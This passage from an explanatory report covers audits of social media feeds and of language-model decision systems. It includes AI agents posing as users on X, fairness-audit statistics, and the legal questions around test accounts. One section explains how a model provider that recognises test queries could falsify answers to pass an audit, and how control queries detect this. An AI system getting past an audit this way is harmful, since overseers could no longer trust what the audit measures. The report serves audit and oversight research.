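The audit counted three types of ad. A formal ad is one that someone pays TikTok to show. A disclosed ad carries the creator's own label, such as "Paid partnership". An undisclosed ad has no label but looks commercial, for example because it shows a discount code. A second AI model sorted the videos using three frames from each. Two researchers checked 113 of the videos and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

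The accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained ads. In the table, "other ads" are the disclosed and undisclosed ones together.

| Interest | Formal ads, adult / minor | Other ads shown to the minor | Share matching the minor's interest | Share on that topic among the other two minors' ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 6 / 21 | 148 | 92% | 6% |
| Fitness | 301 / 0 | 45 | 89% | 5% |
| Gaming | 208 / 7 | 44 | 93% | 0% |

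Solarova and colleagues subtract the last column from the one before it and call the result the profiling effect. For the minors it was between 84 and 93 percentage points. Of these 237 ads, 223 were undisclosed.

They conclude that TikTok follows the law on formal ads. The evidence is thin, because the three minors saw only 28 formal ads between them, and the one interested in beauty saw more than the paired adult. Three of the gaming minor's seven formal ads were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. That difference is significant on the paper's test, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The audit found no clear profiling in formal ads, but it could easily have missed some.

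The result for the other ads is much stronger. The p-values overstate the certainty because there was only one account for each age and interest, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 points in all three topics.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. The paper describes the effect as five to eight times stronger than for adults' formal ads, but that compares different types of ad. For the same types, the adults' profiling effects were 60 to 87 points, not far below the minors'. TikTok probably recommended gaming videos to an account that liked gaming videos, and some of those videos promoted games. To find out whether TikTok matches ads to interests more closely than it matches ordinary videos, an auditor would have to make the same calculation for ordinary videos. The AI model also couldn't detect who had been paid, since someone praising a lipstick may simply like it.

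### The gap in the Digital Services Act

Under Article 3(r) of the DSA, content is an advertisement only if a platform is paid specifically to promote it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer instead, the video is not an advertisement, and Article 28(2)'s ban on profiling minors doesn't apply to it. TikTok has to give creators a way to label such videos, but creators have to apply the label themselves. EU consumer law prohibits hidden marketing, but according to Solarova and colleagues, no EU law specifically requires platforms to stop using minors' profiles to deliver it.

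A lawyer could find this gap by reading the text, but the audit also estimates the share of ads it affects. Of the 265 ads the three minors saw, 237 (89%) fell outside the definition.

Solarova and colleagues want the EU to define advertising by its commercial purpose, make platforms find and correct missing labels, and extend the ban on profiling to everything that definition covers. Under the extended ban, TikTok would have to identify promotional videos and stop matching them to a teenager's interests, while continuing to match everything else. The audit's own classifier suggests that this is feasible, but platform software with a similar error rate would also mistake many ordinary videos for promotional ones.

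### AI agents on X

Solarova's team used a language model only to recognise a topic. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had one play a whole character. Their accounts ran on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

A written persona determined how each account behaved. It gave an age, gender, home town, race, education and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Populist Right" or "Progressive Left". The team drew 14 personas, using census and survey data to make them resemble X's American users. For every post, GPT-4o received the persona, the text, the author's name and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies. It chose to like the post, ignore it, follow the author or read the replies, and a program carried out the choice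 in a web browser.

The accounts had eight sessions a day, each about ten minutes long. Half were on the For You feed, where X's algorithm selects and ranks the posts. The others were on the Following feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

The plan was to have 80 accounts for each persona, split at random into four conditions of 20. In the baseline condition, the profile visible to X matched the persona. The other three conditions each changed one signal: the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the US state that the internet connection appeared to come from. GPT-4o received the same persona in all four conditions.

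This would have made 1,120 accounts, the number in the paper's abstract, but only 826 passed X's sign-up checks, leaving about 15 for each combination of persona and condition. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views.

### Why the persona stays fixed

Let $Y$ be something the auditor measures about an account's feed, such as the share of political posts. Let $\pi$ be the persona, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ two values of a signal that X can see, such as a displayed age of 25 or 55. The quantity that Morosini and colleagues estimate is

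$$\Delta_\pi(s_1, s_0) = E[Y \mid s_1, \pi] - E[Y \mid s_0, \pi]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over many accounts. The same $\pi$ appears in both terms, so the two groups of accounts would respond to any given post in the same way. If their feeds still differ by more than chance, the difference must start with X's response to the signal.

In an invented example, accounts that look 25 and behave like a student see 30% political posts, while accounts that look 55 and behave like a retired teacher see 45%. The 15-point gap combines the effects of displayed age and behaviour. If accounts that look 55 but behave like the student see 32%, displayed age explains 2 points of the gap and behaviour explains the other 13.

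Agents with the same persona can still act differently. If X shows older-looking accounts more political posts, the agents will react to those posts, and X's software will learn from the reactions. The estimate rightly includes this feedback because it affects real users too.

The age pairs on TikTok and the location pairs run by Mosnar and colleagues both separated behaviour from signals, so Morosini and colleagues are too sweeping when they say that existing audits fail to do this. The advantage of the AI agents is that they let the team test the same signal on 14 different patterns of behaviour.

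### What the For You feed amplified

Morosini and colleagues first compared the two feeds that each account saw. If a type of post makes up a share $r_{FY}$ of the For You feed and $r_{FOL}$ of the Following feed, its amplification is

$$A = \left(\frac{r_{FY}}{r_{FOL}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

An asterisk in the table marks results whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
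|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

A large percentage increase can be a small change in the feed as a whole. Toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%, and right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% to about 18.4%.

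Left-leaning personas got more right-leaning posts, while right-leaning personas got fewer left-leaning ones. This doesn't prove that X's ranking favours the right, because the For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If Donald Trump's supporters were posting more than usual after the election, a feed drawn at random from the whole platform might show the same asymmetry. Morosini and colleagues accept that they measured the whole effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone. The whole effect is more relevant to users because they experience the whole feed.

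*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), another audit from the same election, reached a similar conclusion. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most when the platform showed users posts from outside their networks. The comparison between left-leaning and right-leaning users is less certain because it rests on eight personas against six.

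### Age, gender and location

To measure the effect of the signals, the team subtracted each post type's share of the Following feed from its share of the For You feed. Across all personas, changing the signals had little effect on this difference. Of 18 estimates (three signals for six types of post), two were significant at the 5% level. Looking older raised the difference for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and appearing to be in a more urban state lowered it for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Chance alone would produce about one such result, and neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

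The results for individual personas varied much more. Of these 252 estimates, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. For each type of post, a joint test also rejected the hypothesis that no signal affected any persona. The pooled estimates could have hidden these effects, much as pymetrics' overall figures hid gaps in particular jobs.

Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to the same signal differently for different kinds of user. That is plausible, but the personas did not all get the same change. One moved from Alabama to Illinois and another from Massachusetts to California. Nine were made to look older and five younger. The effects could therefore vary between personas even if X responded to each state and age group in the same way for every user. Gender is a better test because every persona switched between male and female, and gender accounted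 for much of the variation in left-leaning and polarising posts.

Each group has about 15 accounts, so a few odd ones can shift an estimate, and the same baseline accounts serve as the comparison for all three signals. One persona "moved" from California to California. The proxies set location only by state, so X probably detected no change, and any measured effect of location on that persona would be noise. Shuffling the condition labels within each persona many times would show how often 26 or more significant results appear by chance. The paper describes the persona-level analysis as exploratory.

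The method could also have missed some real effects, because the agents chose whom to follow from a list that X suggested. If X suggested more political accounts to older-looking users, both feeds would become more political, and subtracting one from the other would hide much of the change.

### How realistic the agents were

GPT-4o opened the replies to 57% of posts, ignored 37% and liked 6%. It followed an author 13 times in 243,259 decisions. Few people use X like this. The model also had no memory of earlier posts, so its responses couldn't change when a subject or joke was repeated.

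These habits were the same in every condition, so they matter less for the comparison of signals than they could for amplification. If left-leaning agents opened the replies to posts that their personas would find outrageous, X's software may have treated this as interest and shown them more such posts, which could explain part of the 80% figure for toxic posts. But on the accounts' first day, when X had little behaviour to learn from, the For You feed already had 38% more toxic posts and 30% more right-leaning posts than the Following feed. The agents' habits are therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though the first-day figures aren't split by the personas' politics.

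X tries to block automated accounts. The agents paused between actions and started their sessions at random times, but a typical account was active on only 12 of the 24 days. Active time was similar in all four conditions, so the missed days probably didn't distort the comparison of signals. A platform could also leave a suspected bot running and show it a different feed, which wouldn't be visible in the activity data.

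The data were also about 19 months old when the paper appeared in July 2026, and they describe new accounts during an unusual month in American politics. The results are good evidence about X in November 2024, but someone would need to run the audit again to get equally good evidence about X now.

### What users could run themselves

None of these audits reports a total cost. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months repeating earlier work, partly because TikTok had changed its website. They published their code, which should save others some of that time. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) lists 100 paid residential proxies among its equipment. Solarova and colleagues mention the cost of powerful computers and of people to watch the bots. The audit of X needed a separate request to a commercial AI model for each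 of its 243,259 decisions.

People who live where the problem occurs don't need proxies to imitate a local connection. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan designed with input from the community, used free browser automation on machines in the country, connected to public networks.

Volunteers could also run accounts by hand if the effect is large. On TikTok, about 90% of the disclosed and undisclosed ads shown to a minor's account matched that account's interest, compared with about 5% of those shown to minors' accounts with other interests. A dozen ads from each account would be enough to show a gap that size, provided the volunteers agreed beforehand on what counts as an ad. The effects on X were much smaller, so automation is close to essential for detecting them. A user would have to classify about 1,800 posts from each feed to have an 80% chance of detecting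 the rise in right-leaning posts from 14.9% to 18.4%, and would learn only about their own account.

### Whether regulators have relied on test accounts

No regulator seems to have based a published decision on an automated feed audit by late 2026. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, but the auditors have made little use of simulated users. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the accounting firms EY and KPMG wrote in 2024. The firms relied mainly on documents, companies' answers and checks of the settings. When checking the ban on profiling minors, Meta's auditors accepted users' stated ages. KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence that changing TikTok's recommendation settings had properly altered the feed throughout the audit period. Test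 accounts running for months could have supplied some of that evidence.

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has acted on a different problem with minors' use of TikTok. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that minors' accounts were not safe enough, partly because minors can make them public (*Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). Anyone can check that setting without testing the feed.

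The closest case comes from New Mexico, whose attorney general sued Meta in 2023. According to CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, state investigators had created accounts posing as children and documented the sexual solicitations these accounts received and how Meta responded. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* reports that the accounts received sexually explicit images even when they had shown no interest in such content.

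In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. The law allows up to $5,000 per violation (JURIST, *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*, 2026), so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal.

The investigators used decoy accounts that posed as children's, with no matched accounts for comparison. The decoys could show what reached those accounts and what Meta did about it, but not how often this happens or whether an adult's account would have been treated differently. The jurors also saw Meta's internal messages and heard from its executives and former employees, so we can't tell from the verdict how much the test accounts influenced it.

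## Auditing a language model that makes decisions, with few queries

The audit of X used a language model to act as the test users. In other audits, the language model is the system being tested, for example when an employer uses one to rank job applicants. An outsider who can query that model chooses every input and sees every answer, which is more control than an outside auditor has over a social media feed. But auditors usually have a limited query budget, which is the number of test inputs they can pay for or are allowed to send.

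Besides the price of queries, *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) mentions providers' limits on how fast customers can send them, and data protection law, which restricts the use of personal data to what is necessary. Realistic inputs are scarce because job applications and patient records are confidential. Each extra group, occupation or language needs its own queries, and the auditor has to start again when the provider changes the model.

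### How many queries one comparison takes

Suppose a model recommends a share near $p$ of the applicants in each of two groups, and the auditor wants to detect a gap of $\delta$ between them. The number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2p(1-p)(z_1+z_2)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $z_1$ limits false alarms and $z_2$ limits missed gaps. For a test at the 5% significance level, $z_1$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$, $z_2$ is 0.84. The formula follows from the standard error of the difference, $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. A measured gap is significant at 1.96 standard errors, and the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80% of audits to detect it.

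With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

so a single comparison takes about 3,140 queries. The table gives the number per group for other cases.

| Gap to detect | Rates near 50% | Rates near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 140 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 570 |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 3,530 |

These are numbers of different applicants. Sending one résumé 1,570 times would measure only how the model treats that résumé.

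An auditor whose data is already fixed can solve the formula for the smallest gap the data could reveal, as *KAISEN* (2026) does for models that predict patients' risks. The median subgroup in its benchmark had 308 patients. With that many people in each group and rates near 50%, a gap would have to be at least 11 points for an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a group is very small, no result can be conclusive, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how small that is. For example, if a model rejects half of all applicants, four rejections out of four prove little, because chance alone would produce them 6% of the time.

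Auditors who write their own inputs can use fewer queries than the formula suggests. They can send each résumé twice, changing only the name, as in the résumé tests of hiring models. Pairs that get the same decision cancel out. If the name changes the decision in 10% of pairs, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 310 pairs, or 620 queries instead of 3,140. Auditors can also vary several traits at once, so that each answer counts towards several comparisons. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) works out the sample sizes for such designs.

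Such an audit costs little if the auditor can query the model directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. At that price, sending it 3,140 résumés of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $10, plus a little for the answers. Keeping the number of queries low matters much more when the model is part of a hiring product with strict limits on use, or when every input has to be a real record.

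### Choosing each query from the earlier answers

Hartmann and colleagues use active auditing, which saves queries by choosing the ones whose answers should reduce the uncertainty most. Their method measures how well a model ranks people in each group. Suppose the model identifies professors from short biographies. Its AUC for women is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen female professor above a randomly chosen woman in another job. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the AUC is 0.95 for men and 0.91 for women, the gap is 0.04.

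The auditor needs a pool of texts for which they already know the group and the correct answer. Both of the paper's case studies used about 50,000. The audit then goes as follows:

1. The auditor sends one text for each combination of group and correct answer, which makes four queries for two groups and a yes-or-no question, and records the model's scores.
2. The auditor trains two copies of BERT, a small language model, to stand in for the model under test. Both have to reproduce every recorded score to within 0.01. Within that constraint, the training pushes one copy towards the largest possible gap between the groups and the other towards the smallest. Any gap between these two is still consistent with the answers, and the midpoint is the estimate.
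3. Both copies score texts that the auditor hasn't sent yet. The auditor sends the 16 on which the copies disagree most, with some extra weight for groups that the queries have neglected so far.
4. The auditor retrains the copies on all the answers and repeats the process, until half the distance between the two gaps falls below a chosen margin, such as 0.02.

For example, after the first round the two copies might give gaps of −0.10 and +0.30, so the estimate is 0.10, plus or minus 0.20. If they then score one biography 0.2 and 0.9 and the real model scores it 0.85, neither copy fits any longer, but the first is much further off and has to change more. As answers accumulate, fewer possible copies fit all of them, and the range narrows.

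One case study used a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. In the other, GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from their biographies, and the gap between men and women was 0.02 to 0.045. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error to fall below a target, compared with the number needed with a random sample that kept the groups in proportion.

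| Model | Target error | Active auditing | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The best result, a 41-fold reduction in queries, is imprecise because the 95% interval for the 5,956 runs from 1,268 to 7,652. Most of the reduction comes from the stand-in models rather than the choice of queries. When the researchers kept the stand-ins but picked texts at random within each group, they needed 457 queries for the hate-speech detector and 512 for GPT-4.1-mini. The last row of the table means little, since an auditor who sent no queries and guessed a gap of zero would have been within 0.05.

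A bigger problem is knowing when to stop the audit. Hartmann and colleagues describe a stopping rule but didn't use it in their experiments. They ran the audits for a fixed number of rounds and compared the estimates with the true gap, which a real auditor doesn't know. The range between the two stand-ins contained the true gap at least 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector, but only 33–37% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini. For GPT-4.1-mini, the range missed by about 0.01 on average, which is large when the gap itself may be 0.02. An auditor who followed the rule could therefore stop early with a narrow range around the wrong number. Until this is fixed, it seems safer to check the result against an ordinary random sample.

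The method also takes four to six hours on a powerful graphics processor, and it needs a model that returns scores, not just decisions. To find the true gap, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini score about 50,000 biographies in advance, so queries weren't scarce in that case. Reducing the number of queries would help most when auditing a product that shows scores but allows only a few hundred queries.

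### Pooling counts from many participants

Auditors can also get enough queries by dividing the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Auditopus, in which participants such as hospitals, employers or campaign groups query the model with their own cases. They keep the cases private and share only how many queries they sent about each of two groups and how many of those got a positive decision.

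The participants have to add up the counts and not average their separate results. In an invented example, one participant sends 90 queries about group A, of which 45 succeed, and 10 about group B, of which 2 succeed, a gap of 30 points in favour of A. Another sends 10 about A, of which 1 succeeds, and 90 about B, of which 36 succeed, a gap of 30 points in favour of B. The average gap is zero. The combined counts are 46 out of 100 for A and 38 out of 100 for B, a gap of 8 points, which is what one auditor with all 200 cases would have found. (If the two participants were testing different jobs, the combined figure could still hide opposite biases, as pymetrics' overall figures did.)

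Nobody can check the counts without seeing the cases, so a participant working for the provider could make up counts. In one test, the open model Qwen2.5-7B labelled 21% of comments mentioning Christians as toxic, compared with 44% of those mentioning Muslims. Biswas and colleagues treated a gap of up to 5 percentage points as fair. When 20 honest participants shared their counts only once, two dishonest ones were enough to make the model pass.

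Auditopus limits the damage in several ways. It admits only approved participants, who sign their reports, so nobody can join under many names. The audit runs in rounds, and everyone reports the same number of queries per round, so nobody can swamp the total. The main protection is that the software compares each new report with the same participant's earlier ones. It checks the mix of groups and the success rate in each group, and takes the largest deviation from the participant's own record, $S$, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8. The report then counts with weight

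$$w = \frac{1}{(1+S)^2}$$

An honest participant whose success rate has been 20% might report 35 successes in 150 queries, where 30 would be typical. The difference is about one standard deviation, so the report gets a weight of about 0.25. If a dishonest participant jumps from 50% to 100% to cancel out the honest reports, the difference is 12 standard deviations, and the report gets the minimum weight of about 0.01.

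Standard defences, such as taking the median, compare participants with one another, so they also discard honest people with unusual cases. The table shows how often a biased model passed as fair when between 1 and 19 dishonest participants joined 20 honest ones.

| Protection | Occupation test | Toxicity test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| Average without the extremes | 41% | 59% |
| Median | 24% | 48% |
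| Auditopus | 3% | 26% |

Auditopus's estimate of the gap was off by 3.4 points on average in both tests. It gave wrong verdicts only on models with a gap of about 6 points, just above the 5-point limit. In the toxicity test, such a model passed 78% of the time, and it still passed 50% of the time when every participant was honest. Models with gaps of 15 points or more never passed, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest.

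The experiments covered only dishonest participants who kept adjusting their reports and didn't work together. Someone who reported the same false rates from the start would be making a cruder attack, but would look consistent and could still do harm. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that such attackers can evade similar checks elsewhere, but argue that they can't respond to the honest reports.

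The system also isn't yet suited to people who can send only a few queries each. Participants sent 300 per round, and they averaged nearly 2,900 each in the test about Christians and Muslims. A record of ten queries is too short for the software to evaluate. A group of rejected applicants could still add up their counts, but they would need another way to check them, such as having someone else resend a random selection of each person's queries.

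### Unrealistic inputs and changing models

A precise audit result is of little use if the test inputs differ from the ones that matter. Hartmann and colleagues chose real texts because hand-written test sentences often differ from what a model handles in practice. But their texts were news-site comments and public biographies, and a model may treat a job application differently. Pooled counts have a similar limit, because they describe only the cases the participants happen to have.

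The model can also change without notice. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (the addresses where providers offer a model) for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities each model gave for the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of 10 providers, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the providers they asked said they couldn't share details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly.

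Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the accessible endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the model's ordinary output. It uses inputs for which two replies are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. Over 23 days, the test detected changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. In one case, the provider's public records confirmed a switch to an entirely different model.

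These checks don't show whether a change affected any group, and some of the changes they detect may come from new hardware. But an auditor can run them constantly and repeat the expensive audit only when they detect a change.

An unchanged model can pass an audit on one computer and fail it on another. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models with different numerical settings. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that were already statistically uncertain, 6 changed, while none of the 43 clear ones did. This result and Auditopus's trouble near its 5-point limit are good reasons for auditors to publish the gap and its interval, not only a verdict.

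### Providers that recognise a test

A provider that can tell test queries from ordinary ones could answer them differently. Using fewer queries makes an audit more vulnerable to this, because each false answer then has a larger effect on the measured gap between groups. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that in an audit of 400 queries split evenly between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of the gap.

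Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its Ad Library, a public database of ads. Meta then repeated the searches and deleted the scam ads it found, according to the report. As a result, the regulators' searches made scam ads seem rarer on the platform than they were.

An auditor can look for such behaviour by including control queries whose normal answers they have already obtained from the model through an ordinary account. If the provider falsifies a share $f$ of its answers and can't tell which queries are controls, the chance that at least one of $k$ controls receives a falsified answer is $1-(1-f)^k$. With 20 controls, an auditor has an 88% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 40 of 400 answers, but only about a 10% chance if it falsifies two.

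Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer many more queries than the auditor will read, while encryption hides which answers those are. A dishonest provider would then have to falsify many more answers to be sure of passing. Because the provider has to take part, this would suit a regulator that can require it, while outsiders have to rely on queries that look like ordinary use.

### What a log adds

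A useful log records each query's exact text, settings and time, the name of the model, and the full answer, including refusals and errors. The dates matter because a change to the model can look like bias. If an auditor sends all the men's résumés in March and all the women's in April, and the provider updates the model in between, the update may create or hide a gap between the groups. Alternating the groups avoids this. If a daily control query shows that the model changed, the auditor can analyse the answers from before and after the change separately.

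Other people can also resend the logged queries, which is the simplest way to check the honesty of both the auditor and the provider. If the answers differ, the dates help show whether the model has changed since. An auditor can publish a hash of the log on the day the test ends. Anyone can later recalculate the hash from the file to confirm that nobody has edited the log, but this doesn't prove that the logged answers were genuine.

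## Whether outsiders are allowed to test

An automated test account with an invented name usually breaks a site's terms of service. Many sites also ban scraping, the automated collection of their pages, and some require permission for any research. For years, American researchers worried that breaking such a rule might be a federal crime. Courts have removed most of that worry, but a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the auditor's accounts, and companies have done both.

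### Fake job seekers and the hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, or five in aggravated cases. In June 2016, four professors and the publisher of the news site The Intercept sued the government, arguing that the law unconstitutionally restricted audits.

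One of them was Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper described the five audit designs. He and Karrie Karahalios planned to have bots browse property websites, each behaving like a user of a particular race, and record which homes the sites showed each bot. Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson planned to post fictitious jobs on hiring sites, create fictitious applicants who differed in traits such as race or gender, and see how the sites ranked the applicants. They would label the jobs as fake so that no real person applied.

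Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the case twice and changed his mind about fake accounts. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), he held that it is not a crime to scrape public pages or to use a bot, which only collects what its owner could have read by hand. But he found that Mislove and Wilson's fake accounts would violate the CFAA, because an account gives access to information that other visitors can't see. He let the two men continue only with their claim that applying the law to them would violate their right to free speech.

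In March 2020, Bates concluded in *Sandvig v. Barr* (US District Court for the District of Columbia) that the fake accounts would not be criminal either. He now read the law as making unauthorised access a crime only when a person gets past an "authentication gate", such as a password check that confirms who is entitled to the information. Mislove and Wilson would use only passwords they had created themselves, on sites where anyone could sign up. Bates reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and give people too little warning to support a criminal charge. He added that enforcing them through criminal law would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature".

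Because the plans weren't criminal, Bates dismissed the case as moot and never decided the free speech question. He also left two practical questions open. One is whether a site can withdraw a researcher's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter. The other is whether an auditor may use false or borrowed business details to enter parts of a site that are closed to the public. (Wilson had once used borrowed details on CareerBuilder.)

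The decision doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) pointed out. The 2018 ruling went against fake accounts, and the 2020 ruling held only that breaking terms of service isn't a crime under the CFAA. Researchers sometimes overstate what the decision allowed. Morosini and colleagues, who consulted a law clinic before running AI agents on X, cite it as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate terms of service.

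### The Supreme Court's ruling in Van Buren

In June 2021, the US Supreme Court decided the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the justices held, by six votes to three, that a person who is allowed to obtain information doesn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. To break the law, the person has to enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them.

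This supports Bates's reading, because a rule against false profiles governs how people use a site, not which parts they may enter. But in a footnote, the Court declined to say whether limits on access must be technical or can also come from contracts and policies. Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found the footnote confusing because he thought the ruling had just answered that question. A site could still argue that a term such as "no automated visitors" makes its pages off limits to bots.

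In May 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough by itself to justify charges. Prosecutors are therefore very unlikely to charge someone like Mislove, although a later administration could withdraw the policy.

Courts have started to apply the same law to AI agents. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent can shop on Amazon for its users, and won an order restricting the agent. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order because it concluded that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's systems in the legal sense (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the judges left open claims based on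 terms of service, and that a more autonomous agent could still break the hacking law. The ruling may help a group that gives volunteers a tool to run in their own browsers, but it offers less to researchers who run the agents themselves, because they are the users.

### Contract claims and closed accounts

An outsider who probably hasn't violated the hacking law, the CFAA, can still be liable for breaking a website's user agreement. The data company hiQ Labs scraped LinkedIn profiles, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit agreed that collecting public profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA. That November, a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using contractors who created fake profiles. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment. hiQ was a business, but a researcher who created fake profiles would break the same agreement.

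Contract claims don't always succeed. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed X's claim against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public web data. His main reason was that X was using its terms to control the copying of posts that belong to its users, which is a matter for copyright law. Bright Data had argued that X couldn't bind the public "simply by posting a link to its terms", Courthouse News reports. Auditors who never open an account can likewise argue that they never agreed to the terms, but auditing a personalised feed usually requires accounts.

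A company can close an account without a court's permission, and the owner has little chance of getting it back by suing. In autumn 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's contract claim against Meta for cancelling its Facebook account. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, the judges held that Meta had acted as a publisher, so Section 230 protected it. Meta could use the same defence against a researcher who sued over a closed account.

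### The NYU and AlgorithmWatch disputes

On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of a research team at New York University and cut off its access to the data in Facebook's public ad library and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts. The team, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising. Thousands of volunteers had installed its browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the ads they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation of why each ad had been aimed at them. The ad library didn't include those explanations. Facebook had ordered the team to stop collecting this data in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election.

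Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had never installed it. The company had reason to be sensitive about this, because in the Cambridge Analytica scandal an academic's app had harvested data on its users' friends, and Facebook later paid the FTC $5 billion in a privacy settlement. The NYU team replied that the only other people whose names the extension collected were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect information about users' friends.

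Facebook also cited the FTC settlement as a reason for disabling the researchers' accounts. Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement doesn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook then acknowledged that the settlement hadn't forced it to disable the accounts. The extension kept working because it ran in the volunteers' own browsers, but the researchers lost the official data they had used alongside it.

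AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group behind the credit-file project, had a similar dispute over Instagram. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on and followed some of the professional creators the project was tracking. The add-on recorded which of the creators' posts appeared in each volunteer's feed, so AlgorithmWatch could compare them with what the creators had posted. It concluded that pictures of people in swimwear or underwear were more likely to appear.

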